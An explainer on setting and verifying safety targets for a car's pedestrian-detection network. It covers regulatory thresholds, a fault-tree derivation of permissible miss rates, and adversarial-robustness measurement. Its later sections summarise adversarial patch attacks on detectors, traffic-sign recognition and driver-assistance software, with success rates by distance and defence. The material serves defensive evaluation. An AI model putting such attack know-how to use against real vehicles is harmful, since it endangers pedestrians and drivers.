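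The European Union suggests a limit on deaths in a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. As Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) quote it in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered". A system that just met both this figure and the Chinese one would average one death per thousand incidents. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues stress that the manufacturer defines its own criterion and may count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead, as long as it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The Commission has since amended the regulation, so a team that wants to rely on the footnote should check the current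 text.

Britain's draft safety principles for automated vehicles set no numerical target. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, proposes ten principles that describe driving behaviour, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to road and weather conditions. The standard is the safety level of "careful and competent human drivers". The department considered targets such as "x% fewer collisions than human drivers" but left them out for several reasons. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to set, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble collecting collision data. Collision statistics also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety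 standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology industry's trade association, supports describing behaviours rather than setting numbers. Parliament still has to approve the final statement.

A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and no manufacturer can do that before its first approval.

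The UN rules on automated driving are closer to the British position. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance on the road (UN News (2026)). When the forum considered the drafts in March, the Japanese co-chair of the working group said they rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise described the draft as setting no single bright-line performance metric. The general standard is again a competent and careful human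 driver. Manufacturers would explain how they apply that standard under proposed guidance, which would treat no single approach as better than the others (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

China's mandatory standard, published in August 2026, seems to be similar. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 for vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) lists duties to maintain safety processes throughout the product's life and to carry out simulation, field and road tests, but no failure rate. Li's 10,000 hours therefore belong to a project that has only just started and should not be read as current Chinese law.

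The British objections apply only to a target that a regulator would check against collision statistics. The company still needs an internal threshold for judging whether the engineer's 8% miss rate is acceptable. All these rules also concern cars that drive themselves, whereas the pedestrian detector assists a human driver, so its manufacturer has to choose a criterion under ISO 21448 and defend it.

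### From a fault tree to a miss rate

Pai (2025) gives a fully worked derivation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, using an aircraft emergency braking system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area closed to aircraft. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Further software decides from a series of images whether a sign is really there, and a controller then triggers the warning. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.

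The calculation starts with a limit on how often the warning may fail. In civil aviation, the allowed probability of a failure falls as its effect becomes more severe. Pilots are supposed to see the signs for themselves, so a failed warning counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the same system allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight. Pai states this figure per taxi operation, although the halving suggests that it applies per sign.

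Pai then draws a fault tree with the failed warning at the top. The causes of this failure include a malfunction of the cockpit warning display, random hardware failures, and a malfunction of the braking controller that occurs because the network and its software did not confirm the sign. The events at the bottom of the tree, which are assigned probabilities, are called basic events. In aviation, these are usually limited to hardware failures, but Pai adds one for the network.

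This needs a justification, since the network's errors are systematic. Pai's answer is that the images themselves arrive with certain frequencies. If P(x) is the probability of meeting image x, and 1_f(x) equals 1 when the network is wrong about x and 0 when it is right, then

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x)

where the sum runs over all possible images. The randomness is in the surroundings, and the result is a legitimate probability that can go into a fault tree. Its value changes when the same network moves to a different airport.

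The next step connects single images to the decision. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, the brakes can slow the aircraft by 6 m/s², and the system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, of travel before the warning has to come. The design allows for 12 images in this window. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, in any order, so the warning fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

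If each image is an independent trial with the same miss probability p, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. Setting the formula equal to the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives p ≈ 0.124. Pai chooses a stricter requirement of at most 0.1, at which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. A network that misses one sign in ten in single images therefore appears good enough for a warning that may fail at most twice in 10,000.

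The limit on p also depends on how many detections the software requires. Requiring 7 instead of 6 would lower the limit to about 0.08, and requiring only 5 would raise it to about 0.17. (Pai reads slightly higher values, 0.087 and 0.177, off a graph.) The earlier assessment used a Poisson distribution with 5 required detections and arrived at a permissible miss rate of 0.19. In the binomial formula, those values give about 4 failures in 10,000, twice the budget.

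The last step is to ask how many test images are enough. The requirement concerns the network's true miss rate over everything it will meet, which nobody can measure, so the team has to estimate it from a sample. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For n independent samples and a tolerance ε,

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

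If the right-hand side may be at most δ, this becomes

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. The formula then gives 26,393 samples. If a network misses 10% of the signs in a test of that size, its true miss rate is very probably no more than 11.2%, which is below the 12.4% limit.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution. Pai mentions that a normal approximation could give a smaller sample. For a miss rate near 10%, it gives about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and confidence. Under either method, halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of images needed.

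### The same calculation for the pedestrian detector

For the car, the team first needs a budget per emergency, which is when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car has to brake hard. The values below are all assumed, and chosen to give the same budget as Pai's so that the rest of the arithmetic still applies. The starting point of 10⁻⁸ is a tenth of the EU's indicative figure, assuming that other kinds of accident need most of that allowance.

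| Quantity | Assumed value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable deaths from missed braking for pedestrians | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour |
| Emergencies | 1 per 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ deaths per emergency |
| Share of emergencies in which the driver does not brake in time | 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per emergency that the driver does not handle |
| Share of collisions without braking that kill the pedestrian | 20% | 10⁻³ failures to brake per emergency |
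| Network's share of the failures | One fifth | 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per emergency |

The remaining four fifths cover hardware, the controller, the brakes and causes the team has not thought of. The machine-learning engineers cannot supply most of these values and need traffic researchers to tell them how often pedestrians step into the road and how often drivers fail to react. The 5% is also an average. Low sun can blind the driver and the camera at the same time, so the driver may be least able to help when the network fails.

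The window of 12 images at 20 images a second lasts 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 8.3 metres. If the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow the car at 8 m/s², it needs about another 15 metres to stop. The pedestrian must therefore be visible from about 23 metres away. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead will be hit, however good the network is, unless she gets out of the way or the car brakes earlier. The team should count such cases in the vehicle's risk but not in the network's budget, and record how it separated them from the rest.

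The team can now write requirements:

- The detection software confirms the pedestrian in time in at least 9,998 of 10,000 emergencies in which she is visible for the whole window.
- It does so whenever the network detects her in at least 6 of the 12 images.
- In single images from the operational design domain, the network misses at most 10% of the pedestrians within the critical distance.
- The test set for the miss rate contains at least 26,393 independent images of such pedestrians.

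The engineer with a miss rate of 8% has met the third requirement if her test set was large enough and the assumed values are right.

Pai leaves out false alarms and concedes that this makes his requirements too optimistic. A safety analysis of the car has to include them, because the car's other safety goal is not to brake hard without cause. That goal needs a limit per hour, since a false alarm can occur on any stretch of empty road. The camera delivers 72,000 images an hour, and each one completes a new window of 12. If the network reported a non-existent pedestrian in 1% of images, independently each time, the car would brake without cause at most about once in 16,000 hours. Lowering the number of required detections from 6 to 5 would make missed pedestrians rarer but braking without cause more common, so the team has to consider both goals when choosing the number.

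In a car without a driver, nobody else brakes in the other 95% of emergencies, so the budget falls by a factor of 20 to 10⁻⁵. The permissible miss rate per image falls only from 0.124 to about 0.078, which seems too small an improvement to make up for the loss of the driver. The change is small because, under the binomial formula, seven independent misses out of twelve quickly become very unlikely as p falls. The target therefore depends heavily on the misses being independent.

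### What attacks and drift do to the assumptions

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. They come from one video of one scene, so consecutive images look alike and the network tends to treat them alike. He defends the model by arguing that it is only used to set the requirements. Engineers must verify those requirements, including the one on the whole operation, with real, correlated sequences.

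He also argues that requirements based on random misses are the minimum needed to meet the budget, because random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. This argument is weak because, if one kind of coat causes all the misses, a network can stay within the limit of 0.1 per image while the car fails to brake in 10% of emergencies, 500 times the budget. The limit per image is a useful early check, but only the requirement on whole emergencies protects the pedestrian.

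Testing that requirement directly takes about 15,000 independent emergencies without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 34,500 for the 99.9% that Pai uses. This may not be much more work than the test on single images, because its 26,393 samples also have to be independent. Ten images of one approach cannot count as ten samples, so the team may need a different pedestrian and scene for nearly every image.

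The second assumption is that the distribution of images is known and fixed. Pai notes that the miss probability may change in the long run as the inputs drift. He proposes describing the operational design domain carefully and considering how long the input distribution will stay stable. In his formula for the failure probability, input shift changes P(x) and concept drift changes 1_f(x).

Suppose the detector misses 5% of ordinary pedestrians and 30% of those in hooded coats. If one pedestrian in ten wears such a coat, the overall miss rate is 7.5%, and the network passes. In a northern winter, when four in ten wear one, the rate is 15%, which is over the limit of 12.4%. The Hoeffding bound doesn't cover this case because it applies only to the distribution from which the team drew its test images, here a southern summer. Adding more images from that summer would make the estimate more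 precise for those conditions, but it wouldn't help estimate the miss rate in a northern winter.

A team can address part of this problem when it sets the target. It can require a miss rate of 0.1 in each region and season separately, which requires a full test set for each, and set an expiry date for the result. Similarly, under the tenth principle of Britain's draft, comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable locations and circumstances. These measures don't help with a shift that nobody foresaw.

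Deliberate attacks break the calculation in a different way. Pai assumes that the processing between camera and network introduces no adversarial changes, and he does not set a requirement for robustness. For future work he proposes to split the permissible error into two parts,

R = R_r + R_g

where R_r covers failures from a lack of robustness and R_g covers ordinary failures on unseen images. He suggests expressing R_r through the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that cause failures. That would work for natural disturbances, whose frequency engineers can estimate from weather records and road data.

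Attacks have no such frequency, because an attacker looks for an x with 1_f(x) = 1 and then makes sure that the car meets it. Ciuffo and colleagues list security attacks as a source of residual risk, alongside hardware failures and functional insufficiencies, but they say there is little experience in the EU of evaluating this risk for automated driving. They refer manufacturers to the UN's cybersecurity regulation and apply their own quantitative methods only to functional insufficiencies.

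A conditional target seems the best option. The team specifies a class of attacks, such as printed patterns on clothing up to a certain size, and requires the detector to find the wearer in a given share of emergencies. The team can test this without knowing how many attackers there are, but it cannot include the result in the sum of failure probabilities without estimating how often such attacks will happen. If the team takes a number like R_r = 0.02 from a table of weather disturbances and uses it as the allowance for attacks, the budget will wrongly appear complete.

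### BMW's way of breaking down the target

The car industry's standards give little help with this arithmetic. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and got it approved. For such systems, they write, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into performance that engineers can verify for each component, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 then assumes that this has been done and that the AI component already has target metrics or error rates.

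This criticism looks fair because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the older standards, although the critics have their own framework to offer. Pai found a similar gap in earlier research on pedestrian detection in cars, which gave examples of performance targets but little explanation of how they followed from the safety objectives.

Werling and colleagues also object to the principle in ISO 26262 that developers resolve every error they identify. Their example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate her to within 1 metre along the road. No current perception system can do this every time, and intensive testing will always find violations. The requirement makes sense only if it specifies a permissible failure probability.

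Their framework obtains such probabilities from scenarios. Engineers identify the hazardous scenarios, design a system with redundant parts, and collect data on how often each part fails in each scenario. They then simulate many random cases to estimate the risk for the whole vehicle, and analyse which uncertainties affect the result most. If the risk is too high, they change the design and repeat the analysis. BMW's engineers therefore mostly start with measured failure rates and check whether the total is acceptable, whereas Pai starts with a budget and calculates the permissible miss rate. The two approaches complement each other, since a team needs a provisional target before it has anything to measure.

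A simplified example in the paper shows why they work with components. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss her 0, 1 and 2 times. The authors add 1 to each count and divide by 1,002, which allows for the chance that a sensor with no misses so far will still fail some day. The estimated failure probabilities are

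p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002

and the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

To reach the same estimate by testing the finished car as a black box, the team would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, which is 100 times as much data as it needs when it uses its knowledge of the design.

This calculation also requires independence, but between sensors instead of between images. Each trial is a whole encounter in which a sensor either detects the pedestrian early enough or does not, so similarity between consecutive images does not matter. Independence between a camera and a radar is easier to justify for a printed jacket, which should leave the radar echo unchanged, than for heavy snow, which can degrade several sensors at once. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework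 includes a separate step for dependent failures. Ciuffo and colleagues allow a similar decomposition for EU approval if the system's architecture shows that the individual weaknesses are independent to a certain degree. They also warn against simply adding up residual risks, because the relevant cases tend to occur under rare and unusual conditions.

According to Werling and colleagues, these difficulties do not arise at Levels 0 to 2, where an attentive driver is the fallback. Their example is a lane-keeping system with a permissible rate of one failure per 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can check in field tests. The pedestrian detector also falls within these levels, but it is harder to test because emergency braking is needed only once in 1,000 hours on the assumed figures, whereas lane keeping works continuously. To observe 15,000 emergencies in ordinary traffic, the test cars would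 have to drive 15 million hours.

The team will therefore rely on simulation and staged tests with dummies, and must weight each scenario by how often it occurs on real roads. If the weights come from last year's traffic in another country, the calculated risk will be wrong for the cars now on sale. This is one reason BMW's framework includes field monitoring after release.

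## Measuring resilience to adversarial inputs

The conditional target for adversarial inputs refers to a stated class of attacks, so engineers measure a detector's robustness against a *threat model*, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The same network's measured robustness can differ greatly between threat models, so a single number can't describe it.

### Describing the attacker

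In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) test three driving agents in simulation. These agents are programs that turn sensor data into steering and braking. The attacker tries to make the car stop or leave its lane, and has a full copy of the neural network but no access to the rest of the agent's software. The attacker can print one pattern and place it on a road, sign or building, but can't alter it afterwards or tamper with the GPS or lidar readings.

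A *white-box* attacker has the network's internal weights. A *black-box* attacker lacks them, and may develop a pattern on another network and hope that it transfers. White-box access is the cautious assumption for a safety test, since an attacker may be able to extract the software from a purchased car. The attack feasibility rating in the TARA also depends on the attacker's access, so the safety and security teams should work from the same description of it.

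The threat model also limits the size of the change. For digital changes, engineers usually limit the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a printed patch, engineers limit its area and position and restrict its colours to those a printer can produce. Within those limits, the pixels inside the patch can change by any amount.

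How well a defence performs can depend on the shape of the adversarial patch and the object it is on. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on photographs of people with digitally added patches. When one defence looked for suspicious patches and filled them in, square patches still succeeded in 12.4% of images and rectangular ones in 63.5%. Training the detector on patched stop signs cut the success rate of one stop-sign attack from 72.8% to 19.0%, but patches on people still succeeded about two times in three. A supplier who reports only the 12.4% or the 19.0% therefore tells the carmaker very little about how well the detector resists adversarial patterns on jackets.

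### Measures for single images

Let f be the model and let x₁ to xₙ be test images with correct answers y₁ to yₙ. Write a(x) for the altered image that a particular attack produces from x within the allowed limits. *Accuracy under attack* is the share of images on which the model is still right:

accuracy under attack = #{i : f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ} / n

The *attack success rate* is usually the share of errors among the images that the model got right before the attack:

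ASR = #{i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(a(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ} / #{i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

If the detector finds 92% of pedestrians in unaltered images and an attack hides 40% of the pedestrians it found, its accuracy under attack is about 55%. Some researchers calculate the attack's success rate over all images instead, which counts pedestrians the detector would have missed anyway. Researchers also define errors differently. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if no box overlaps the object, the class is wrong, or the box is badly placed.

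The *smallest perturbation* that causes an error is a property of each image:

r(x) = min{‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y}

A *certified radius* R(x) is the size below which a robustness certificate rules out such an error, so R(x) is never larger than r(x). *Certified accuracy* at size ε is the share of test images that the model gets right and for which R(x) is at least ε.

None of these figures is a probability of failure on the road, so none can serve as the probability of a basic event in a fault tree.

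### An optimistic figure and a guaranteed one

Engineers can test robustness by attacking the model or by proving that certain attacks can't work. An attack-based test is a search for an altered image that causes an error. If the search finds one, the model has failed on that image. If the search finds nothing, a better search might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an optimistic figure. A proof has the opposite bias, because a model may withstand changes for which nobody can prove that it does. For any size of change,

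certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A toy detector shows how far apart the two ends can be. It looks at only two brightness values, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and reports a pedestrian when its score s is above zero:

s = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.3

For the image (0.6, 0.5) the score is 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the detector reports a pedestrian. The attacker may change each value by at most ε.

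Suppose the tester only tries darkening both values by the same amount. The score reaches zero at (0.3, 0.2), so the tester reports 0.30 as the smallest harmful change. A better attack brightens x₁ and darkens x₂, and the score reaches zero at (0.75, 0.35), a change of 0.15.

Intervals give a simple proof that no change smaller than 0.10 can hide the pedestrian. If ε is 0.10, then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Their sum is at least 0.9 and their difference at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0. The proof underestimates the lowest possible score because it takes x₁ at its lowest for the sum and at its highest for the difference, and no single image has both.

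The certified radius is therefore 0.10, the true value is 0.15, and the weak attack's estimate is 0.30. An exact method would treat each max(0, ·) as two cases and get 0.15. Each such unit can double the number of combinations of cases, so exact verification suits small networks and narrow questions much better than a full pedestrian detector.

The true worst-case accuracy on a real test set is unknown, but attacks and verification can give a range for it. Suppose a detector finds 920 of 1,000 pedestrians in unaltered images. It still finds 640 of them after an attack alters the images, and a verification program proves that 410 would be detected under any permitted alteration. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore between 41% and 64%. These results don't show whether the detector meets a 60% requirement. A stronger attack that left only 550 pedestrians detected would show that it fails.

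*Randomized smoothing* gives a statistical guarantee for networks that are too large to verify exactly. The engineer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most frequent answer has a probability of at least p (above one half), no change with an L2 size below

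R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter that answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so a large majority can't disappear. The engineer has to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and σ = 0.25 gives R ≈ 0.62.

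The guarantee holds for the majority vote, not for the original network, so the car would also have to take the vote. At 20 images a second and 1,000 copies of each image, the network would have to run 20,000 times a second. The formula is for networks that pick a class, so engineers have to adapt it for networks that draw boxes around objects.

A radius of 0.62 is also very small for a camera image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.62 reaches the limit. A printed pattern on a jacket might change 1,600 pixels by 0.5 in each of three colours. That change has an L2 size of about 35, more than fifty times the certified radius.

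Some certificates are designed for patches and typically rely on covering parts of the image in turn, so that at least one version no longer contains the patch. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ObjectSeeker, which uses this kind of masking, took 96.6 times as long per image as the plain detector. It also did poorly against patches that overlap the object, as a pattern on a jacket always does.

### From one image to a whole approach

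An attacker in the street can't edit the pixels in a camera image, and *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls pixel-by-pixel changes infeasible as physical attacks. An attack with a printed pattern is harder because the pattern has to work from many distances and angles. In *Off the Rails* (2026), which tests networks that plan a car's path, collision rates were 38.4% with pixel changes and 13.6% with a physical-style patch.

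Distance matters especially for braking. Wu and colleagues fixed a printed patch to a real stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away:

| Distance to the sign | Attack success rate, undefended detector |
|---|---|
| 20 to 12 m | No effect |
| 12 to 8 m | 78% |
| 8 to 4 m | 100% |
| 4 to 1 m | 46% |

Suppose a patterned jacket behaved in the same way. At 50 km/h, the car has to detect the pedestrian between about 23 and 15 metres away, so a pattern that works only within 12 metres takes effect too late to prevent braking, provided the controller keeps braking once it has started. At 20 km/h, with the same brakes and the same window of 12 images, the car has to detect the pedestrian between about 6 and 3 metres away. The pattern worked every time over most of that range. An average success rate over the whole approach would hide this difference.

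*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses a better measure for pedestrians, the longest uninterrupted time for which the detector misses one. In one physical test, with a patterned sheet of A4 paper on the pedestrian's chest, the detector missed her for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until the car reached her. According to the paper, failures farther away are unlikely to matter much. That holds for the car in this test, which covered the last 4 metres at no more than about 7 km/h, but a car travelling at 50 km/h must already be braking when it is 4 metres away.

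The car's software can also undo or amplify errors in single images. Under the rule of 6 detections in 12 images, a pattern must hide the pedestrian in at least 7. The table compares independent misses with a pattern that works for the whole approach or not at all:

| Share of images in which the pattern hides her | Not confirmed, if misses are independent | Not confirmed, if the pattern works throughout or not at all |
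|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 30% |
| 50% | 39% | 50% |
| 70% | 88% | 70% |

If an attack succeeds on 30% of single images, the system could miss one wearer in 25 or nearly one in three. Engineers need to record whole approaches to find out which is closer.

### Signs and cars on the market

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, written for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial attacks on real cars. They used four 2023 and 2024 car models from brands popular in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs. The researchers printed patterns from three published attacks, each developed on two publicly available networks, and drove towards the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. They tested 30 combinations of attack, network, sign and car, with three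 runs each.

The attack worked in all three runs for two combinations, both involving the stop sign function of the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks.

One likely reason is memory. The researchers showed a sign to each car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could have detected it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If fⱼ is the success rate in stretch j, then

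hiding succeeds with probability f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack succeeds in all five 3% of the time, while an appearing attack succeeds in at least one 97% of the time. When the researchers recalculated the success rates of three hiding attacks, one fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, another from 47.5% to 5.2%, and the third from 87.1% to 45.1%.

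The formulas assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. If lighting makes a pattern work in every stretch or in none, hiding succeeds half the time in the example above, rather than 3%. The hiding figures may therefore understate the risk, although the tests on real cars were also reassuring.

Three runs are also very few, since an attack that fails in all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The attackers in the study did not know the cars' networks, so we can infer little from the results about attackers who do. The memory also wouldn't help a pedestrian detector much, because pedestrians, unlike signs, move.

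### Testing the whole car

In a *closed-loop* test, the car acts on the network's output, and its movement changes what the camera records next. Such tests are needed because a network's errors often have no effect on how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused misdetection rates above 70% without necessarily changing the car's driving. Wong and colleagues found that some agents' steering controllers and GPS-based rules overrode the errors that the attack caused in the network. An attack's effect also depends on the driving situation. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a patch clearly degraded detection when vehicles passed in opposite directions but hardly did so in right turns, while painted camouflage showed the reverse.

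The measures should follow from the safety goals. Route completion and lane violations, which Wong and colleagues use, suit an attack that stops or steers a car. For automatic emergency braking, other measures fit better:

| Safety goal | Closed-loop measure |
|---|---|
| The car shall not fail to brake for a pedestrian in its path | Share of approaches in which the car does not brake in time |
| | Collision rate |
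| | Speed at impact, or distance left after stopping |
| The car shall not brake hard without cause | Hard stops with nobody in the path, per approach or per hour |

Speed at impact captures the harm from late braking. If a pattern delays confirmation by six images, or 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels another 4.2 metres before it brakes. If it would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian, it now hits them at about 29 km/h. A test that records only whether the car braked would count this as a success. *RACF* (2026), a study of a small self-driving platform's response to stop signs, reports braking delay as an average over successful stops only. This is reasonable if the failures are reported too, but the average alone leaves out the worst cases.

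*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a closed-loop study that comes close to the braking example. The researchers connected OpenPilot, a driver assistance program that people can install in their own cars, to a driving simulator. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios. The researchers inserted errors of the size that earlier studies had reported for patches, rather than showing the camera a patch. These errors made OpenPilot misjudge the distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 to 38 metres, its own steering path, or both. Six scenarios, two starting distances, three kinds of error and ten repetitions made 360 runs.

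Without further protection, every run ended in an accident. For errors in distance, the protections performed very differently:

| Protection | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the same manipulated data | 19% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, plus limits on the software's commands | 45% |
| Emergency braking with independent data | 100% |

If emergency braking relies on the same camera network as the rest of the car, an attack can disable both at once. Adding protections did not always help. When researchers falsified distance and steering together, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver and emergency braking together prevented only 50 to 52%, because emergency braking had priority and overrode the driver's response.

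Chen and colleagues measured what happens after an attack has fooled the network, not how often a patch would fool it. They also assumed that the independent data were correct. Even without any attack, the car crashed in 12 of 120 runs, so the attack did not cause every crash in the main results. Ten of those 12 crashes happened in a scenario where the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop.

A study of the opposite error shows why such controls are essential. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patterned T-shirts could make a simulated car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. One pedestrian with the pattern did not stop the car in any of ten runs, even though the driving agent reported more stop signs than pedestrians. Two pedestrians who shared the pattern and walked along with the car stopped it in five of ten runs.

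The researchers then repeated the test with an ordinary picture of a red flower, which stopped the car in three of ten runs. Plain T-shirts stopped it in one of ten. Both differences from the original test's five in ten could easily be chance (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.65 for the flower and p ≈ 0.14 for the plain T-shirts). The result is still useful to a safety engineer because it suggests that the car may brake without cause for harmless clothing, a functional insufficiency that needs no attacker.

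### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, is an overview and sets no requirements. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues describe it in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* as background information on existing methods. Part 1 groups these methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Accuracy on a set of attacked images is a statistical measure, the interval calculation for the toy detector is a formal one, and a drive towards a printed sign is empirical.

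Part 2, a full standard from 2023, gives a methodology for using formal methods. An engineer following it has to define the domain of inputs over which a property should hold, such as every image within a certain distance of a test image, and then try to prove that it holds throughout that domain. ISO has also planned a third part on statistical methods.

The series provides terms and methods for testing the robustness of neural networks in general, but it doesn't specify which attacks matter for a pedestrian detector or how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. Pavlitska and colleagues likewise count it among the general documents that only partly cover the limitations of neural networks in cars. The carmaker has to take the threat model from its TARA and the pass mark from its safety goal.

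Alagarswamy and colleagues show how such a pass mark could work in an audit. They propose 50 requirements and apply three of them to a network that classifies German traffic signs. One requirement, which they strongly recommend at every ASIL, is that performance stay within an "allowed worst-case error". The auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the procedure, and gives a pass or fail verdict. Their example threshold is an accuracy above 90%, which experts would have to replace with a justified value. The network failed both tests, with an accuracy of 79% in simulated heavy rain and 21% under a digital attack.

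### How the measurement goes wrong

The most common problem is testing with weak attacks. A defence may look strong because the tester used an attack that wasn't designed to get around it. *AD²* (2026), a study of a run-time detector of manipulated inputs, assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and leaves those who do to future work. A carmaker can't assume this, because thousands of people can buy its product and take it apart.

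Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew about their defence, which randomly generates slightly different detectors for each image and combines their results. An attacker who knew only the original detector succeeded on 19.5% of images. With more knowledge, the success rate rose modestly in some tests, to at most 25.7%, but fell to between 15.3% and 18.4% in several others. An attacker with more knowledge could ignore it and use the old pattern, so the lower figures show that those attacks were not the best available. Wu and colleagues suggest that the defence makes effective attacks harder to find, which is plausible but doesn't guarantee that attackers won't find them.

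Other defences only hide the model's *gradients*, which measure how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Many attacks use gradients to choose how to change the image. If the toy detector rounded its score to 0 or 1 before reporting it, a tiny change to the image would almost never change the output, so these attacks would have no direction to follow and would find no errors. The detector would still miss the pedestrian at a change of 0.15. A tester should suspect hidden gradients if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, if random changes do better than a directed search, or if an attack still fails when it can change the image without limit. The remedy is to repeat the test with attacks that don't need gradients.

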